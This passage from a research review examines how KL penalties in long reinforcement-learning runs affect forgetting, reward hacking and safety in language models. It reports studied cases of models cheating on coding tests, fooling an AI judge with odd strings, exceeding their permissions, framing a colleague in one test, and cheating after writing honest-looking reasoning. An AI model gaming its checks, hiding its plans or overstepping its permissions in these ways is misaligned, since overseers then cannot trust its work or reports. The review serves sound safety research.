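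The helpfulness and safety specialist was trained with the same recipe, even though part of its reward came from a learned reward model. In an audit, the reward model gave a score of at least 3 to about 88% of the responses that violated the safety policy. The team therefore gave the minimum reward to any response that a safety judge marked as a violation, regardless of its other scores. This targets a known kind of bad behaviour more directly than a KL penalty would, but it depends on the judge's accuracy and the range of training prompts.

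The report also compares reasoning traces from weaker and stronger checkpoints. On one contest problem, the weaker model guessed where a function reached its minimum and answered 704. The stronger one derived four candidate values, ruled out one that violated a condition, and correctly answered 240. In other examples, stronger models tested their own arguments on small cases, ran unit tests, and gathered evidence from a code repository before editing it.

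These examples show plausible improvements in reasoning, but the team chose them to illustrate each pattern and didn't report how often the patterns occurred. DeepSeek did count words associated with reflection and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training. Neither team tested whether the written reasoning became more accurate or less accurate as a guide to how the model reached its answers.

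### Why the reports are hard to compare

The table lists the restraints in each recipe, with clip limits applied to single tokens.

| Recipe | Starting model | KL coefficient | Reference policy | Allowed importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | Fine-tuned on some reasoning | 0.001 | New every 400 updates | Up to 11 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Trained on R1's outputs | 0.0001 | New when progress stalled | 0.8 to 1.4 |
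| ProRL v2 (NVIDIA) | Trained on R1's outputs | Not given | New every 200 to 500 steps | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| *DAPO* | Pretrained | 0 | None | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| *Magistral* Medium | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | None | Upper limit 1.26 to 1.28 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | No reasoning traces | 0 | None | 0.4 to between 2.5 and 5 |

The recipes also differ in model size, data, response length, learning rate and the age of the samples. Each developer typically describes one main run, and repeating it to test a single regularizer would take a lot of compute. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, and Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. Developers therefore test individual changes in shorter runs or on smaller models, where failures that develop slowly are less likely to appear.

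Runs that recovered are also more likely to be published. NVIDIA and Microsoft both describe collapses as problems that their methods solved. A developer whose run never recovered has less reason to write about it, so nobody can estimate from these reports how often a given recipe fails.

The measurements are mostly benchmark scores. Mistral also checked other abilities and found that training on text maintained or improved instruction following, tool use and image understanding. DeepSeek and Microsoft tested the safety of their finished models, but both had added safety training by then, so the results don't isolate how the long reasoning runs affected earlier behaviour.

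In *Scaling Up RL*, the team reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Those scores covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle, so damage to any other behaviour would not have triggered a reset. If a reset had happened for another reason, the new reference model would have included that damage.

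## Behaviour measured after long or repeated training

In most experiments, reinforcement learning erases less of a model's earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a KL penalty. The penalty has a clearer effect on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the scorer. It prevented reward hacking in one set of tests and mostly delayed it in another. Very few of these runs lasted more than 1,000 steps, so the results are weak evidence about runs of several thousand.

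### Forgetting after one new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning over many hyperparameter settings, using GRPO for Qwen and a simpler policy-gradient method for the robot. The reward was success or failure, with no KL penalty. The runs were short, and reinforcement learning made one pass through the data. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on older benchmarks, which for Qwen included general knowledge, coding and truthfulness, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

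To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies could score perfectly. They collected about 500 results for each training method, counting intermediate checkpoints. A quadratic curve in the forward KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93% and total variation distance 80%. The Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which elastic weight consolidation penalizes, explained only 58%. For the language models, the forward-KL curve explained 71%.

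They attribute the low KL divergence to training on the model's own samples. A variant that only reinforced correct answers forgot as little as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. They also prove that, for a suitably simple family of policies, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions and can converge to a different policy. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two equally correct answers, the nearest successful policy would have kept both, but nearly every run settled on one.

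Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks as well as competition mathematics and two safety datasets. Training took two passes through the data, which is roughly 190 to 310 updates if batch size counts prompts. The table gives changes in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

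| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Setting it to zero gave a similar balance of gain and loss, except when Llama models learned instruction following. The age of the samples mattered more. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of it.

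Chen and colleagues found a looser link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52. One Llama model had a forward KL of 70.6 after GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle but lost nothing on average. A Qwen model fine-tuned on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions had a forward KL of 3.0 but lost 14 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more than fine-tuning despite a larger KL divergence. KL divergence can therefore help compare runs on the same task, but no single value is safe for every task.

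The protection may also have a limited range. Chen and colleagues simulated the two kinds of training with mixtures of two normal distributions, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reverse KL, which represented reinforcement learning, left the old part nearly intact when the new target was close. When they moved the target further away, reverse KL began to lose the old part too. A long run that keeps learning new behaviour could move far enough for this to happen, even if a 300-step run does not.

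*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares R1-distilled models, which had already learned to reason, with versions that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, and finds a negligible loss of instruction following. This is somewhat reassuring, but instruction following is only one ability, and it is easy to test.

### Many tasks in a row

Learning several tasks in succession is a harder test, because small losses can add up. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five sequences of text or visual reasoning tasks, the longest with ten tasks. Training on later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by only 2.47 points on average. But each sequence had 500 steps in total, or 50 per task in the longest.

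Their explanation is that the tasks share reasoning skills. If $g_i$ and $g_k$ are the gradients for two tasks, a small step of size $\eta$ toward task $k$ changes the expected reward on task $i$ by about

$$\eta\, g_i^\top g_k.$$

In the ten-task sequence, 82% of task pairs had gradients that pointed at least partly in the same direction, so a small step on one task usually helped the other. But comparing gradients gives only a local approximation, from which we can infer little about the effect of a large change.

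Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found much more forgetting when the tasks had less in common. They trained vision-language models on medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts in turn, using about 22,000 examples in total. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, in percent, right after each task and at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses whole-response importance ratios.

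| Method | Right after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Continual policy optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Abilities the model had before the sequence also declined. Its average score on a set of outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 50.9 after GSPO.

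In Luo, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty reduced forgetting by about 40% in the 4-billion-parameter model but did not consistently improve final accuracy across model sizes. Their conclusion that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting is therefore too strong for that model. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty toward the policy from before each task raised final accuracy by 5.4 points through better retention but lowered it by 5.0 points through weaker learning of the new task.

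A likely reason for the weak protection is that the penalty uses prompts from the new task, whereas forgetting is a change in the answers to old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove a bound for the old prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $K$ is the KL divergence between whole responses there, averaged over the old policy's responses, expected reward on the old task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

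To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, $K$ would have to be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token for a 1,000-token response. Even an exact KL penalty on the new prompts doesn't control $K$, though it can help indirectly because the same weights produce both sets of answers. This may be why KL divergence on a new task predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs.

Continual policy optimization, the method in the last row, doesn't need the old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalizes later changes to them. Luo, Wang and colleagues derive it from the same local quadratic as elastic weight consolidation, but they penalize the absolute change in each weight instead of its square. With a squared penalty on the same weights, final accuracy was much lower, at 57.4%. The absolute penalty resists small and large changes equally, while the squared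 penalty has almost no slope near its anchor, so it lets many weights move a little, and the anchor then moves with them at the next task.

Replaying old tasks is another option when the prompts are still available. Luo, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of each batch with earlier prompts and had the current policy answer them again. In the ten-task sequence, this raised final accuracy from 49.9% to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% from training on all the tasks together. Reusing stored answers from an earlier policy lowered accuracy to 47.5%. Across all five sequences, the gain came from better learning of new tasks, and retention was slightly worse than without replay.

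### What the penalty does to reward hacking

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* directly tests the KL penalty against a flawed scorer. Small Qwen models were trained on grade-school mathematics, and either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge scored their answers. The judge was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table shows true accuracy in percent. The last column is for gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the reward gradient and so favours policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly.

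| Scorer | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Training without the KL penalty ruined the 1.5B model, while training with it produced a useful one. When the program did the scoring, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and the larger model's hardly at all. Gradient regularization did better in every comparison without keeping the policy near a reference, so staying close to the initial model isn't the only way to limit this kind of hacking.

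The same paper has some evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping would. In chat training with a learned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one, even though the researchers could stop either run early. These runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, so the penalty may only have delayed reward hacking.

In coding tasks, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute mostly saw a KL penalty delay cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems with three known ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before the tests could fail. The prompt included a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them. Every model learned to cheat under most of the KL coefficients tested (0, 0.005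 and 0.02). In a further sweep of coefficients up to 0.1 on a 32-billion-parameter model, lower coefficients led to earlier and more consistent cheating.

The size of the reward, 4 points for passing the tests, helps explain this. Under the exact penalized objective, the penalty for making a behaviour certain is $-\beta\log p$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. Even for a one-in-a-million cheat, the penalty would be only 0.28 points at $\beta = 0.02$ and 1.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that has just read a description of the cheat is far more likely than that to try it, so the penalty would be smaller still. These figures are only a rough guide because GRPO-style training rescales rewards, but they suggest that a penalty of this strength couldn't have outweighed the reward for cheating.

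In some of the longer runs, a model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and then it learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. A test during the collapse would have falsely suggested that the problem had gone away.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates reward hacking or the trained policy mostly inherits it from the initial model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes evidence for both views. In theory, a KL-regularized policy with a 0-or-1 reward should inherit it, because accepted answers keep their original odds relative to each other. If the initial model gives a correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 3% of the time, the best policy gives the wrong one about 9% of the time as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero.

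Real training differs from this because all prompts share the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that hacking increased when an exploit worked on more problems, and that giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect. Training on each of those problems reinforces the same exploit, whereas correct answers differ from problem to problem. The kind of training the paper examines often used a weak KL penalty or none.

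### Safety and honesty

The safety results so far depend more on what the reward covers than on the KL penalty. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests whether models finish a task without exceeding their permissions. When permissions were restricted, the initial model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for any violation raised it to 91.7%. The instructions and the optimization framework stayed the same, so the change in reward accounts for the difference.

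The formula for the best KL-regularized policy shows when such damage should occur. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response is safe and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, the change in the probability of a safe response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(s,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

If safe and unsafe responses earn the same rewards equally often, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at the optimum, however small $\beta$ is. Being unsafe usually doesn't help solve a mathematics problem. Suppose instead that a model initially stays within its permissions in 70% of attempts, and that it succeeds in 40% of those attempts but in 90% of the attempts where it exceeds them. As $\beta$ shrinks, the share of attempts that stay within the permissions falls to about 51%.

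*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers preserves safety guardrails, and proves an upper limit on how far a safety score can drift under a KL penalty. The argument is plausible for mathematics, where safety and reward are largely unrelated. But the KL divergence in the theorem is an average over the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the limit doesn't cover harmful requests.

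Chen and colleagues' two safety datasets provide some evidence about such requests. In most cases, average performance outside the new task fell only slightly after GRPO, with or without a KL penalty. But the average includes mathematics and general knowledge, so gains elsewhere could partly hide a loss on safety. Both safety datasets also test a single exchange, which is easier than an agentic task where breaking a rule helps the model finish.

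A 2025 Anthropic study found that reward hacking led to misbehaviour on unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues looked for the same effect in their own runs. Their models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently show wider misalignment. A 7-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment rate of 4.0% with no KL penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02. They usually tested the checkpoint just after cheating peaked, so these rates don't measure the effect of thousands of further steps.

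The highest rates came from models that were first trained on synthetic documents about the cheats. After reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, one of these models framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at a test designed to elicit such behaviour. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. Using such a model as the reference for a KL penalty would help preserve the misbehaviour, because the penalty discourages departures from the reference policy's behaviour, whether good or bad.

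The penalty may also make cheating harder to notice. When Golechha and colleagues compared a penalty coefficient of 0.02 with no penalty, models trained with the penalty more often worked through an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway. One possible explanation is that cheating takes only a few unusual tokens while openly planning it takes many more, so a penalty that adds up over tokens favours leaving the plan out of the reasoning. The result comes from two pairs of runs, and Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the penalty caused it.

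### Does good behaviour depend on staying near the pretrained model?

Some people who discuss these risks think a KL penalty does little more than keep text fluent. A model can write natural paragraphs that lead to a harmful plan, and the choice of plan may account for only a small part of the total divergence. Others think closeness to human-like text rules out many bad strategies, because a model trained on human writing would almost never propose them. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly selects among things people might do, which makes it safer than the game-playing systems of the 2010s that searched for any action with a high score.

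The reward-hacking results fit the first view fairly well. The KL penalty worked best against a policy whose known tricks were strange strings of brackets and tags, and did much less against cheats that look like ordinary lines of code. This comparison is only suggestive because the models, tasks and penalty strengths all differed between the two studies. However, Cohen and colleagues also showed with their silent teacher that a simple bad habit can fit within a small KL budget.

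The second view also has good evidence, although it concerns sampling and not the penalty. When Golechha and colleagues removed the description of the cheats from the prompt and relied on the synthetic documents, both Olmo models still learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models did learn when the prompt described the cheats. All the runs without the description had a KL coefficient of zero, so the GPT-OSS models probably failed to learn to cheat in those runs because they rarely or never tried the cheats, and reinforcement learning can't reward something the policy never does.

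A strategy's rarity offers less protection as a run gets longer. If a strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, it has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in a run the size of InstructGPT's (256,000 responses) and over a 99% chance in one the size of R1-Zero's (5.3 million). Training also changes the odds, since each new habit can make another more likely. Foreign words spread through MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning only as Microsoft AI allowed longer responses.

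A direct test would be to train the same model for several thousand steps with and without a penalty for diverging from the initial model, and regularly measure its refusals, honesty and respect for permissions on prompts outside the training set. The released models from long runs can't replace this test, because much of their good behaviour may come from later safety training.
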